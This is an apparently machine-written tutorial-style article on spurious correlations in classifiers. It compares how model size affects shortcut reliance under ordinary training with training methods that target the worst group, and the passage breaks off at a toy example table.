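# Model capacity and spurious correlations: do smaller models avoid shortcuts, and how does training for the worst group differ from ordinary training?

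## What is a spurious correlation, and how is reliance on one measured?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association in the training data between the label a classifier has to predict and a property of the input that does not determine that label. For example, most photographs of water birds show water, so a classifier can often tell water birds from land birds by using the background and ignoring the bird. It will then misclassify a duck in a wood. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) describes a more harmful case from medicine, in which networks for recognising pneumonia relied on the metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

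The term comes from statistics, where a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and night light. The phase of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night, but shifting the tide would not change the light, because the phase of the moon accounts for both. Machine learning uses the term more loosely, and the experiments described below do not test for causation. The researchers name a property that a classifier should not need, then check whether the classifier's accuracy holds up when the link between that property and the label breaks. Ye and colleagues note that this matters in practice because such links tend to change when the data come from somewhere new. Their formal definition calls the property "non-predictive" of the label, which is hard to take literally, since the problem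 arises because the property predicts the label rather well in the training data.

### Training for the average

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which papers write as θ. It takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label. Researchers fit the parameters on training data, a set of examples with the right label y attached, and then estimate accuracy on test data that they have kept out of training. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction: the loss is small when the model gives the right label a high probability and large when it gives that label a low one. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

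$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

"Risk" is the expected loss, and "empirical" means that the training examples stand in for the population they came from. Every example has weight 1/n, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data has 1% of the weight, and a rule that fails on all such examples can still have a low average loss. Reweighting and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) change how much these examples count. The formula also does not distinguish between the bird and the background, so ERM favours using the background if that lowers the average loss.

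### Groups and the worst group

To make the failure visible, researchers sort examples by both the label y and the spurious attribute a, which for the birds is the background. Examples with the same label and attribute form a group, g = (y, a), so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The bird itself is the core feature, the part of the input that determines the label. A shortcut is a prediction rule based on the spurious attribute.

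Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In its training set, about 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and about 95% of the landbirds appear on land. The table gives the number of training images in each group and the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background.

| | Water background | Land background |
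|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | 100% (1,057 images) | 0% (56 images) |
| **Landbird** | 0% (184 images) | 100% (3,498 images) |

This classifier labels 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, which is 95%. On the other 240 it is wrong every time. Those 240 make up the minority groups: the groups that are rare in training and in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If Acc_g is the accuracy within group g and p_g is that group's share of the data, the two standard measures are

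$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} p_g\,\text{Acc}_g = 95\%, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \text{Acc}_g = 0\%.$$

Some papers report the worst-group error, the highest error rate in any group, and subtracting it from 100% gives the worst-group accuracy.

Real networks fall somewhere between this extreme and a classifier that uses only the bird. In slides for a talk on the same paper, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues reported the test accuracy of a network they had trained by ERM. It was right on 99.6% of landbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water, but on only 79% of landbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy was 97%. A network that used only the background would have scored zero on the last two groups, so this one was also using the bird. Still, its accuracy on waterbirds was 35 percentage points lower when the background was land instead of water.

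That gap between two groups with the same label is better evidence of a shortcut than the 60% alone, because a group can have low accuracy for other reasons, such as wrong labels. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) notes that groups in real datasets may differ in how many wrong labels they have, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) notes that Waterbirds contains some. Worst-group accuracy is therefore only a proxy for reliance on the spurious attribute, though usually a good one.

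Training accuracy is useless as a proxy for worst-group test accuracy. The ERM network with 60% worst-group accuracy on test images had reached 100% in every group on the training images. It had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land, but in a way that did not carry over to new images. The literature uses "memorisation" to mean fitting an example through its incidental details like this.

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. *Mind the GAP*, a 2024 paper on a training method for such problems, reports 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. Without reweighting, the background-only classifier would score 50% on these images. Researchers usually compute the accuracy of each group and then weight the groups by their shares of the training set, which brings the figure back to 95%. An average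 accuracy on Waterbirds is thus an estimate of accuracy on new data with the training set's skewed mix of groups.

### The three standard datasets

Sagawa and colleagues compared training methods on Waterbirds and two other datasets, and later work has kept returning to all three.

Waterbirds is a partly artificial dataset. Its makers cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). Because they chose the backgrounds, each image falls clearly into one of the four cells. The training set has 4,795 images, with 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land.

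CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, fits it less well. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, as the dataset records it. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, the smallest group. According to the counts in LaBonte and colleagues, 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond. A classifier that labeled every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time, while one that labeled everyone not blond would be right 85% of the time. The useful shortcut therefore applies only to men, who are almost certainly not blond. Blond men are the only group that is both rare and misclassified by this shortcut. Labeling every woman blond would also misclassify the women who are not, but they are the largest group.

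MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the second sentence. Crowdworkers produced the training data, and negation words appear disproportionately in the contradictions. Three labels and two values of the attribute make six groups. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. About 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, so the word is a strong cue, but only 7% of pairs contain one. A classifier that used only this cue would be close to guessing on the other 93%.

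Accuracy on a small group is noisy even when the dataset is large. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a point. For an ERM network with a worst-group accuracy of 47.8%, Sagawa and colleagues estimate that the small sample gives a standard deviation of 3.7 points. A gap of two or three points in worst-group accuracy between a small network and a large one on CelebA is therefore not convincing evidence of a real difference.

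The datasets may also not measure the same thing. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) set three conditions for a valid benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different training methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much like other benchmarks in which spurious correlations cause similar difficulty. MultiNLI met the first two conditions and failed the third. Waterbirds and CelebA did considerably better on the third, though their rankings of methods agree only mildly. Bell and colleagues also compared ERM with a model they penalised for using the spurious attribute. The penalised model predicted the worst group's labels much better on Waterbirds and CelebA, but slightly worse on MultiNLI, which suggests that negation words are not the main source of difficulty in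 MultiNLI. Results on MultiNLI are therefore weaker evidence about shortcuts.

### What "simple" and "large" mean

A "simpler" model can mean several things, most obviously one with fewer parameters. Reducing the number of parameters can mean making the layers narrower (less width) or using fewer of them (less depth), and off-the-shelf networks mix the two. In the ResNet family of image classifiers, as LaBonte and colleagues list it, ResNet-34 has more layers than ResNet-18 at the same width, and 21.3 million parameters rather than 11.2 million. ResNet-50 has four times the listed width of ResNet-34 but only slightly more parameters, 23.5 million, because the two networks use different building blocks. If ResNet-50 did worse than ResNet-18 on some minority group, we could not tell whether width or depth was the cause.

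Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues used a cleaner design that varied one thing at a time. On CelebA, they changed only the width of a ten-layer ResNet, from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they gave a logistic regression, a basic linear classifier, between 1 and 10,000 randomly generated features of each image.

Stronger regularisation and shorter training can also make a model "simpler" without changing its number of parameters. The common form of regularisation adds a penalty on large parameters, λ‖θ‖², to the loss, and a larger λ keeps the model further from an exact fit. Early stopping ends training before the fit is complete. Sagawa and colleagues tried both on ResNet-50. For Waterbirds, they raised λ from 0.0001 to 1.0 and, in separate runs, cut training from 300 passes through the data to one. With either change, the network no longer fitted all of its training images.

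A model's capacity is the range of functions it can fit. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds. Representational capacity is the set of functions the model can express under some setting of its parameters. Effective capacity is the set of functions the model can reach under a given training procedure on at least one dataset. Adding units or training for longer raises effective capacity, while regularisation and early stopping limit it. A large network stopped early may therefore have less effective capacity than a small one trained to the end.

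Standard networks have very large effective capacity under standard training. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that several successful architectures could memorise their training data, and Arpit and colleagues describe the same experiments as showing that deep networks can fit pure noise. A model is overparameterised if it can fit every training example without error, and underparameterised if it cannot. Which term applies depends on the data, so the number of parameters alone does not settle it. For example, LaBonte and colleagues trained versions of the language model BERT with up to 109 million parameters on the 206,175 pairs of MultiNLI, and no size reached 100% training accuracy.

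A model's capacity limits what it can fit but does not determine how it fits the training data. An overparameterised network can fit the Waterbirds training set by using the birds, or by using the backgrounds and memorising 240 exceptions. Which of these training produces may depend partly on the features. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) use "simple" to describe features, meaning roughly the directions in which the data vary most. A preference for such features (simplicity bias) is different from the simplicity of the model.

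The two questions are whether a smaller model relies less on shortcuts than a larger one, and what changes when training focuses on the worst-served group rather than the average loss, which ERM minimises. They belong together because every experiment on model size also uses some training objective, and a result under one objective may not hold under another.

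## Why might a smaller model rely on a shortcut less, or more?

A small model may rely on a shortcut less because it cannot memorise many exceptions. If training penalises errors on the minority groups heavily, the model has to learn a rule that covers them, such as one based on the shape of the bird. Sagawa and colleagues explained their results this way in their paper on overparameterisation. Their training gave extra weight to the minority groups, where an underparameterised model that used the background would have a high loss. A larger network could use the background and memorise the birds that did not fit.

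A smaller model may instead rely on the shortcut more, because the shortcut is often simpler than the core feature. Water is a large patch of one colour, while a duck and a pheasant differ in details such as the bill. A small model may therefore be able to learn the shortcut but not the core feature. This simplicity argument and the memorisation argument rest on different assumptions about which rules the model can represent and what the training objective rewards.

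### A model that can hold only one rule

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images of birds. The background matches the label in 950 of them and suggests the wrong label in the other 50. A rule based on the bird's shape is wrong on 10% of each group, perhaps because some birds are half hidden. The model is so small that it can learn only one rule, based on either background or shape, and it cannot memorise any image.

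| | Errors on the 950 | Errors on the 50 | Average error | Average error if both kinds count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Background rule** | 0 | 50 | 5% | 50% |
| **Shape rule** | 95 | 5 | 10% | 10% |

ERM favours the background rule, which makes 50 errors against the shape rule's 100. The model's small size does not prevent this, because it can get the 50 misleading images wrong. If each misleading image counts 19 times as much as each of the others, the two kinds have equal total weight and the shape rule has a much lower weighted error. The same small model would have a worst-group accuracy of 0% under ERM and 90% under reweighted training. The memorisation argument therefore depends on the extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues made it only for reweighted training, and they found that ERM did badly on the worst group at every model size.

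The general condition is short. Let m be the minority share of the training data and e the error rate of the core rule. The shortcut is wrong on the minority and nowhere else, so its average error is m, and ERM prefers the shortcut when

$$m < e.$$

Giving both kinds equal weight replaces m with one half, and the shortcut is then the better choice only if the core rule is less accurate than a coin toss. In Waterbirds, m is about 5%, so a one-rule model trained by ERM would do better to use the bird than the shortcut only if it could recognise birds with more than 95% accuracy. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly reports that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

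If the core rule has different error rates on the two kinds of image, the condition becomes

$$m\,(1 - e_{\text{min}}) < (1 - m)\,e_{\text{maj}}.$$

The left side is the share of images that switching to the core rule would correct, and the right side is the share it would newly misclassify. In the example, the switch corrects 45 images and newly misclassifies 95. Clearer photographs or more minority examples could make the corrections outnumber the new errors without changing the model's size.

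### A model that can combine both cues

Real classifiers do not have to choose a single rule, which is the main thing the example leaves out. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out that when the two features are correlated, even the statistically optimal classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree. They therefore measure shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's.

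Suppose the bird is clearly visible in 80% of the images of each kind, and the shape rule is always right on those. On the other 20% it does no better than chance, so its overall error is still 10%. A model with room for both cues could use the shape when the bird is clear and the background when it is not. It would be wrong on only 10 of the 1,000 images, all misleading ones in which the bird is not clear. Its average accuracy would be 99% and its worst-group accuracy 80%.

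Under ERM, then, extra capacity could raise worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80%, the opposite of what the memorisation argument suggests for reweighted training. Worst-group accuracy would not reach the shape rule's 90%, because ignoring the background would increase the average error from 1% to 10%. Weighting the two groups equally would produce a tie, because the combined model is wrong on none of the majority and 20% of the minority, which averages 10%, the same as the shape rule. Minimising only the worst group's error would select the shape rule.

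The example also assumes that the shape rule is as easy to represent and learn as the background rule, but according to the simplicity argument, the shape rule is harder.

### The price of a complex rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put complexity and accuracy on one scale. They treat learning as compression, where the aim is to record the training labels in as few bits as possible. A good rule shortens the record, but the rule itself also takes bits to describe. For a rule p and N training examples, the expected cost, apart from the uncertainty that no rule could remove, is

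$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. The core rule is worth its extra complexity when

$$N\,\big(D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{core}}\big) > L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}.$$

If the core rule predicts the labels better than the shortcut, enough data will always make it the better choice. In the 1,000-image example, the background predicts better. Its 5% error leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label, while the shape rule's 10% error leaves about 0.47. The background rule is also simpler, so more data of the same kind would never make the shape rule the better choice. If the 1,000 images were balanced, the background would carry no information about the label, and each label would take a full bit to encode without the shape rule. The shape rule would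 then save about 531 bits in total, and it would be worth learning only if its description took fewer bits than that. Balancing the data therefore removes the reason to use the shortcut, but it does not guarantee that a learner with a strong preference for simple rules will find the core rule.

A preference for simple features can also protect against a shortcut, if the shortcut is complex. Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, and added two kinds of spurious cue. One was the digit's colour, a simple feature, and the other was a watermark from a bank of random patterns, which a network can use only by memorising the patterns. As the amount of data grew, the networks moved from simple features to complex ones, as the theory predicted. Limiting the data can therefore keep a network from using a complex spurious cue, while avoiding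 a simple one such as colour takes more data. The experiments varied the data and the features rather than the size of the network, so they apply to small models only by analogy.

### Simplicity bias in large networks

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that a large network may not use a complex rule even when it can represent one. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions even when the network could represent complicated ones. The researchers measured how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as possible from that feature alone.

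The synthetic examples have 50 coordinates. In one dataset, the first coordinate is linear: positive examples lie above zero and negative examples below, so a single cut separates them. Each of the other 49 is a "5-slab" coordinate, in which positive and negative examples occupy five alternating regions, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one coordinate is enough to predict every label. In an image version, each picture has a handwritten digit, which is the simple feature, above a photograph. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck.

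High accuracy on such data does not show which feature a network uses, so Shah and colleagues randomised one feature at a time. They replaced its value in each example with one drawn at random from the whole dataset, which breaks the feature's link with the label, and left everything else unchanged. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depended on that feature, and if accuracy stays the same, the network did not use it.

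Under ERM, the networks relied entirely on the linear coordinate. Randomising it reduced their performance to chance, while randomising all the slab coordinates at once had no effect, even on the confidence of the predictions. The same happened with 2,000 hidden units and data that had 249 complex features and only one simple one. On the image dataset, ResNet-50 and three other standard architectures used the digit and not the vehicle, although one of those architectures reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone. Neither a penalty on large parameters nor dropout, another form of regularisation, removed the bias towards the simple feature.

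In these datasets the simple feature always predicted the label, so the networks had little to gain from learning another. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear coordinate so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, while the 7-slab coordinates could predict all of them. Networks with one or two hidden layers and 100 to 300 units per layer still relied on the noisy coordinate alone, and their test accuracy was 94–95%. The same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed that coordinate, so they had the capacity and the data to learn the better rule but did not learn it when the noisy coordinate was present. Under the one-rule condition, they would have used the slabs, whose error rate is zero. Accuracy on the training data was between 98% and nearly 100%, so the networks must have memorised most of the noisy examples.

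Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a more general version for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. Under some technical conditions, if one feature separates the classes linearly and the features are independent given the label, the trained network depends on that feature alone. They also found that networks trained on Waterbirds depend on only a few directions in the input. This is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because those directions could describe the bird just as easily as the background.

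Simplicity bias can explain reliance on spurious features only if those features are simple, which Shah and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. This is plausible for backgrounds, which usually cover more of the picture than the bird does. Hermann and colleagues made images containing a circle and a square, each of which predicted the label by its colour. They found that a ResNet-18 relied too much on whichever shape was larger, even when its colour was the less reliable guide.

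Their other experiments give some evidence that simpler models rely less on shortcuts. They generated data with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut with a much stronger signal. Linear models showed little shortcut bias. Adding a nonlinear hidden layer produced a bias, and adding more layers increased it. The training was ordinary, with no extra weight on the minority, so the memorisation argument cannot explain this result. But a linear model could learn both features here, which is not always the case.

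### When the core rule is out of reach

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the standard example of a rule that no linear model can represent. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1, and the label is positive if they differ and negative if they are the same. A linear model predicts the label from the sign of the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The scores for the two cases in which the inputs differ, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), add up to 2b. Both scores must be positive, so b must be positive. The scores for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also add up to 2b, but both must be negative, so b would have to be negative too, and no choice of weights can satisfy both requirements.

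If we add a third input that usually equals the label, a linear model trained with ERM will learn to use only that input. Reweighting the groups equally makes the third input useless, and the lowest average loss a linear model can then reach is the loss it has with all its weights at zero. This task therefore needs more capacity than a linear model has. A network with four hidden units can compute XOR exactly, as half of |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|.

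Having enough capacity to learn XOR does not ensure that a network avoids the shortcut. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied the XOR task with a linear shortcut and many irrelevant inputs, d inputs in all. They proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training in small steps on batches of examples, learns the shortcut first. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, after roughly as many examples as it would take to learn XOR without the shortcut. Training minimised the ordinary average loss, and every batch was new, so the network had no fixed set of examples to memorise. The theorem covers a wide range of widths, and making the network wider within that range does not help.

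In the proof, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow exponentially early in training. The shortcut gets a far larger initial push because a single input carries information about the label, while XOR requires a unit to respond to two inputs jointly. Soon the network classifies the majority examples correctly and with confidence. These examples then contribute little to each update, so the XOR weights almost stop growing.

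The theorem requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as d grows, and the outcome can change if it does not. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority share, some units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly, although the shortcut remained in other units. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that relying too heavily on the shortcut causes large losses on the minority, which push the shortcut weights back down. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) similarly proposes that once a network has fitted the shortcut, the minority supplies a larger share of the remaining gradient, which can be enough to overcome simplicity bias in capable models.

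Gradient descent can favour a shortcut for a while even when the core feature is linear and perfectly reliable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) considers a linear model with a core feature of strength β_c and a spurious feature of strength β_s. In terms of the minority share m, its condition for simplicity bias is

$$\beta_s\,(1 - 2m) > \beta_c.$$

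If training starts with all weights at zero, the two sides of the condition are proportional to the first update to each weight. The factor 1 − 2m appears because the minority examples push the spurious weight in the opposite direction. If minority examples make up 5% of the data, a spurious feature 12% stronger than the core feature satisfies the condition. The core feature always predicts the label correctly here, so selecting the more accurate rule would always favor the core feature.

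Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that simpler shortcuts generally made the core rule slower to learn, and that even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core rule caused some delay. They used rules such as parity, the product of several inputs that are each 1 or −1. XOR is the two-input case, and a product of more inputs is harder to learn. They trained two-layer networks of 100 units on the average loss, with unlimited new data, and counted the passes needed to learn the core rule. The strength of the correlation mattered little until the shortcut agreed with the label about 80% of the time, after which the delay grew quickly. The networks eventually learned the core rule even at 99% agreement, but with a limited dataset, slower learning went with worse final performance.

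Once one part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible, the gradient that teaches the core rule to the rest is 4m(1 − m) times what it would be without the correlation, where m is the minority's share of the training data. For a 5% minority, that is 0.19, or about a fifth. This reduction accounts for part of the delay in learning the core rule, and it begins earlier when the shortcut is simpler.

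Qiu and colleagues also found that the network divides into units that learn the shortcut and units that learn the core rule. Under certain assumptions, they showed that the shortcut units stop receiving any gradient towards the core rule, so they take up capacity without contributing to it. They infer that a small enough network might never learn the core rule. If so, small models might rely on shortcuts more, even under an objective that eventually leads larger models to the core rule. The main experiments did not test this inference, because they kept the width at 100 units.

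## How does training for the worst group differ from training for the average?

Under ordinary training (ERM), a group's influence on the model depends on its size. The memorisation argument for small models works only if training gives rare groups more influence than their size would, as reweighting, subsampling and group DRO all do.

### The four objectives

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average training loss in group g, and let G be the number of groups. Since $p_g$ is the group's share of the data, the ERM objective is

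$$\text{ERM:}\quad \sum_{g} p_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

Reweighting divides each example's loss by its group's share:

$$\text{Reweighting:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) \;=\; \sum_{g} L_g(\theta).$$

Weighting each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training data gives every group the same total weight. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land.

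Subsampling keeps all of the smallest group and randomly discards examples from the others until every group is that size. It then minimises the ordinary average loss on the set S that remains:

$$\text{Subsampling:}\quad \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group alone:

$$\text{Group DRO:}\quad \max_{g}\,L_g(\theta).$$

The table shows what this means for Waterbirds.

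| | Weight of waterbirds on land | Weight of landbirds on land | Images used |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 1.2% | 73% | 4,795 |
| **Reweighting** | 25% | 25% | 4,795 |
| **Subsampling** | 25% | 25% | 224 |
| **Group DRO** | 0–100%, depending on the losses | 0–100%, depending on the losses | 4,795 |

For a fixed model, the expected loss on a random subsample equals the reweighted loss up to a constant factor. But the images that subsampling discards have no influence on training, and it discards a lot of them. Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of CelebA.

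In a short training run, reweighting can come close to subsampling the majority. Researchers often reweight by drawing examples so that each group is equally likely to come up, rather than by multiplying the losses. In 4,795 such draws from Waterbirds, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while only about 29% of the landbirds on land appear at all. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) therefore point out in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that reweighted training with early stopping amounts to subsampling the majority.

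ERM needs only the class labels. The other three methods also need a group label for every training example, so someone has to record the background of each photograph. None of them needs group labels at test time, because the finished model predicts from the image alone.

Group labels also matter when researchers use a separate validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group test accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO across four datasets. To compare the objectives fairly, researchers therefore have to choose settings the same way for each.

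### From general DRO to groups

Group DRO is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), an idea that Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, trace to a 1958 paper on an inventory problem. DRO looks for the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in some set $\mathcal{Q}$, the uncertainty set:

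$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

The uncertainty set should contain the distributions the model might face after training. If it contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM.

A common choice is a ball of all distributions within a certain distance of the training distribution. This requires no group labels, but Sagawa and colleagues note that a wide ball can make the model too pessimistic, because the worst distribution in it may be implausible.

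Suppose the ball contains every reweighting of the training data that gives no example more than 1/k of the total weight. The worst distribution then spreads its weight evenly over the k examples with the highest loss. The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so k can be at most 56 if the ball is to include data made up entirely of them. With k at 56, the worst distribution consists of the 56 hardest images from any group, including any that are mislabeled or barely show the bird. New data would hardly ever look like that, and training for it could make the model worse on the data it will actually be used on. A smaller ball avoids this but excludes large changes in the proportions of the groups.

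Group DRO uses what the researchers already know about the spurious attribute. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\}.$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group g, and $q_g$ is the group's weight in the mixture. The weights can change freely, but the examples within a group cannot become harder. ERM trains for the mixture in which each group's weight is its share of the training data, and reweighting trains for the mixture with equal weights.

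The loss under a mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g$, a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the four losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the equal mixture has a loss of 0.7. Shifting weight to the last group raises the loss until it reaches 2.0, when that group has all the weight. No mixture is therefore worse than the single group with the highest loss, although mixtures of groups that tie for the highest loss are equally bad. The worst-case loss is then the maximum of G group losses, which removes the need to search over infinitely many mixtures.

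If a model's expected loss is at most 0.5 in each of the four groups, its expected loss is also at most 0.5 on any mixture of those groups. This bound does not cover a new background such as snow, because none of the groups contains it.

### The online algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would mean computing every group's loss on the whole dataset after each update. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running weight $q_g$ for each group and adjusting the weights and the model together. The weights start out equal, and each step of the algorithm is as follows:

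1. Pick a group g at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y)))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size. The higher the loss, the more the weight grows.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This lowers the weights of the other groups.
4. Update the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on this example, in proportion to the group's weight:

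$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y)).$$

Here $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. The update follows the gradient of $\sum_g q_g L_g$ when averaged over the random choice of group. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues used a batch of examples at each step. Training took less than 5% longer than ordinary SGD for the same number of passes through the data.

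Suppose there are two groups with equal weights and losses of 0.1 and 2.0, and the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.1. A batch can contain examples from both groups, and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a form of the update that changes all the weights at once:

$$q_1=\frac{0.5\,e^{0.01}}{0.5\,e^{0.01}+0.5\,e^{0.2}}=\frac{1.010}{1.010+1.221}\approx 0.453,\qquad q_2\approx 0.547.$$

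In the one-example version above, drawing from the hard group would raise its weight to 0.550, while drawing from the easy group would raise the easy group's weight only to 0.5025.

If the losses stayed the same, the ratio of the two weights would grow by about 21% with every update. The hard group would have 87% of the weight after 10 updates and 99% after 25. Usually the losses do change, because the growing weight directs training towards the hard group. If $L_g^{(s)}$ is the group's loss at update s, its weight after t updates from an equal start is

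$$q_g \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\eta_q\sum_{s=1}^{t}L_g^{(s)}\Big).$$

The weights depend on each group's total loss so far, so a group that was hard early in training keeps its extra weight until the other groups' totals catch up. The weights settle only when all groups that still have weight have the same loss.

With $\eta_q=0$, the weights stay equal and the algorithm is just reweighting. With a very large $\eta_q$, almost all the weight can go to one group after a single update. An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Even gradual updates can cause problems at the start of training, when, according to *Breaking Spurious Correlations*, group DRO is sensitive to noisy minority examples. Its method therefore keeps the weights equal for the first few passes through the data.

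### The convergence guarantee

Sagawa and colleagues proved that their algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss if the loss is a convex function of the parameters. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so no local minimum is worse than the global one. The loss is convex for logistic regression but not for deep networks.

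Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between the lowest achievable worst-group loss and that of the average of the parameters over T steps. The theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\;\le\;2G\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log G\big)}{T}}.$$

The constants are upper limits on the size of the parameters ($B_\Theta$), on how fast the loss changes with them ($B_\nabla$) and on the loss itself ($B_\ell$). Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The bound also grows slightly faster than the number of groups, partly because picking groups uniformly makes the updates noisy.

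Soma and colleagues instead pick each group with probability $q_g$ and use its gradient without scaling it. They report a bound that is better by a factor of about √G, and prove that no algorithm can improve on their best bound by more than a constant factor. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) finds a subtle problem in their analysis but reaches a similar rate. Its algorithm needs on the order of G log G/ε² examples to come within ε of the optimum, compared with G² log G/ε² for the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, a difference that matters more with 100 groups than with the four in Waterbirds.

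None of these theorems applies to the networks tested on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, because the losses of those networks are not convex. Sagawa and colleagues also tested the network from a single point in training, while the theorem is about the average over all steps. The evidence that the algorithm works for deep networks is therefore experimental.

### Fixed and adaptive weights

Reweighting sets each group's weight by its size, while group DRO sets it by its loss. If all the groups are the same size, reweighting and subsampling are identical to ERM, even if one group is much harder than the rest. Group DRO would still give the harder group more weight. If a rare group is easy, reweighting may give it more weight than it needs.

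A model with one parameter, θ, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose group A is 95% of the data and has loss θ², while group B is the other 5% and has loss 4(1 − θ)². Group A's loss is lowest at θ = 0 and group B's at θ = 1, so no single value of θ is best for both.

| | θ | Loss of A | Loss of B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 0.17 | 0.03 | 2.73 | 0.17 |
| **Reweighting** | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
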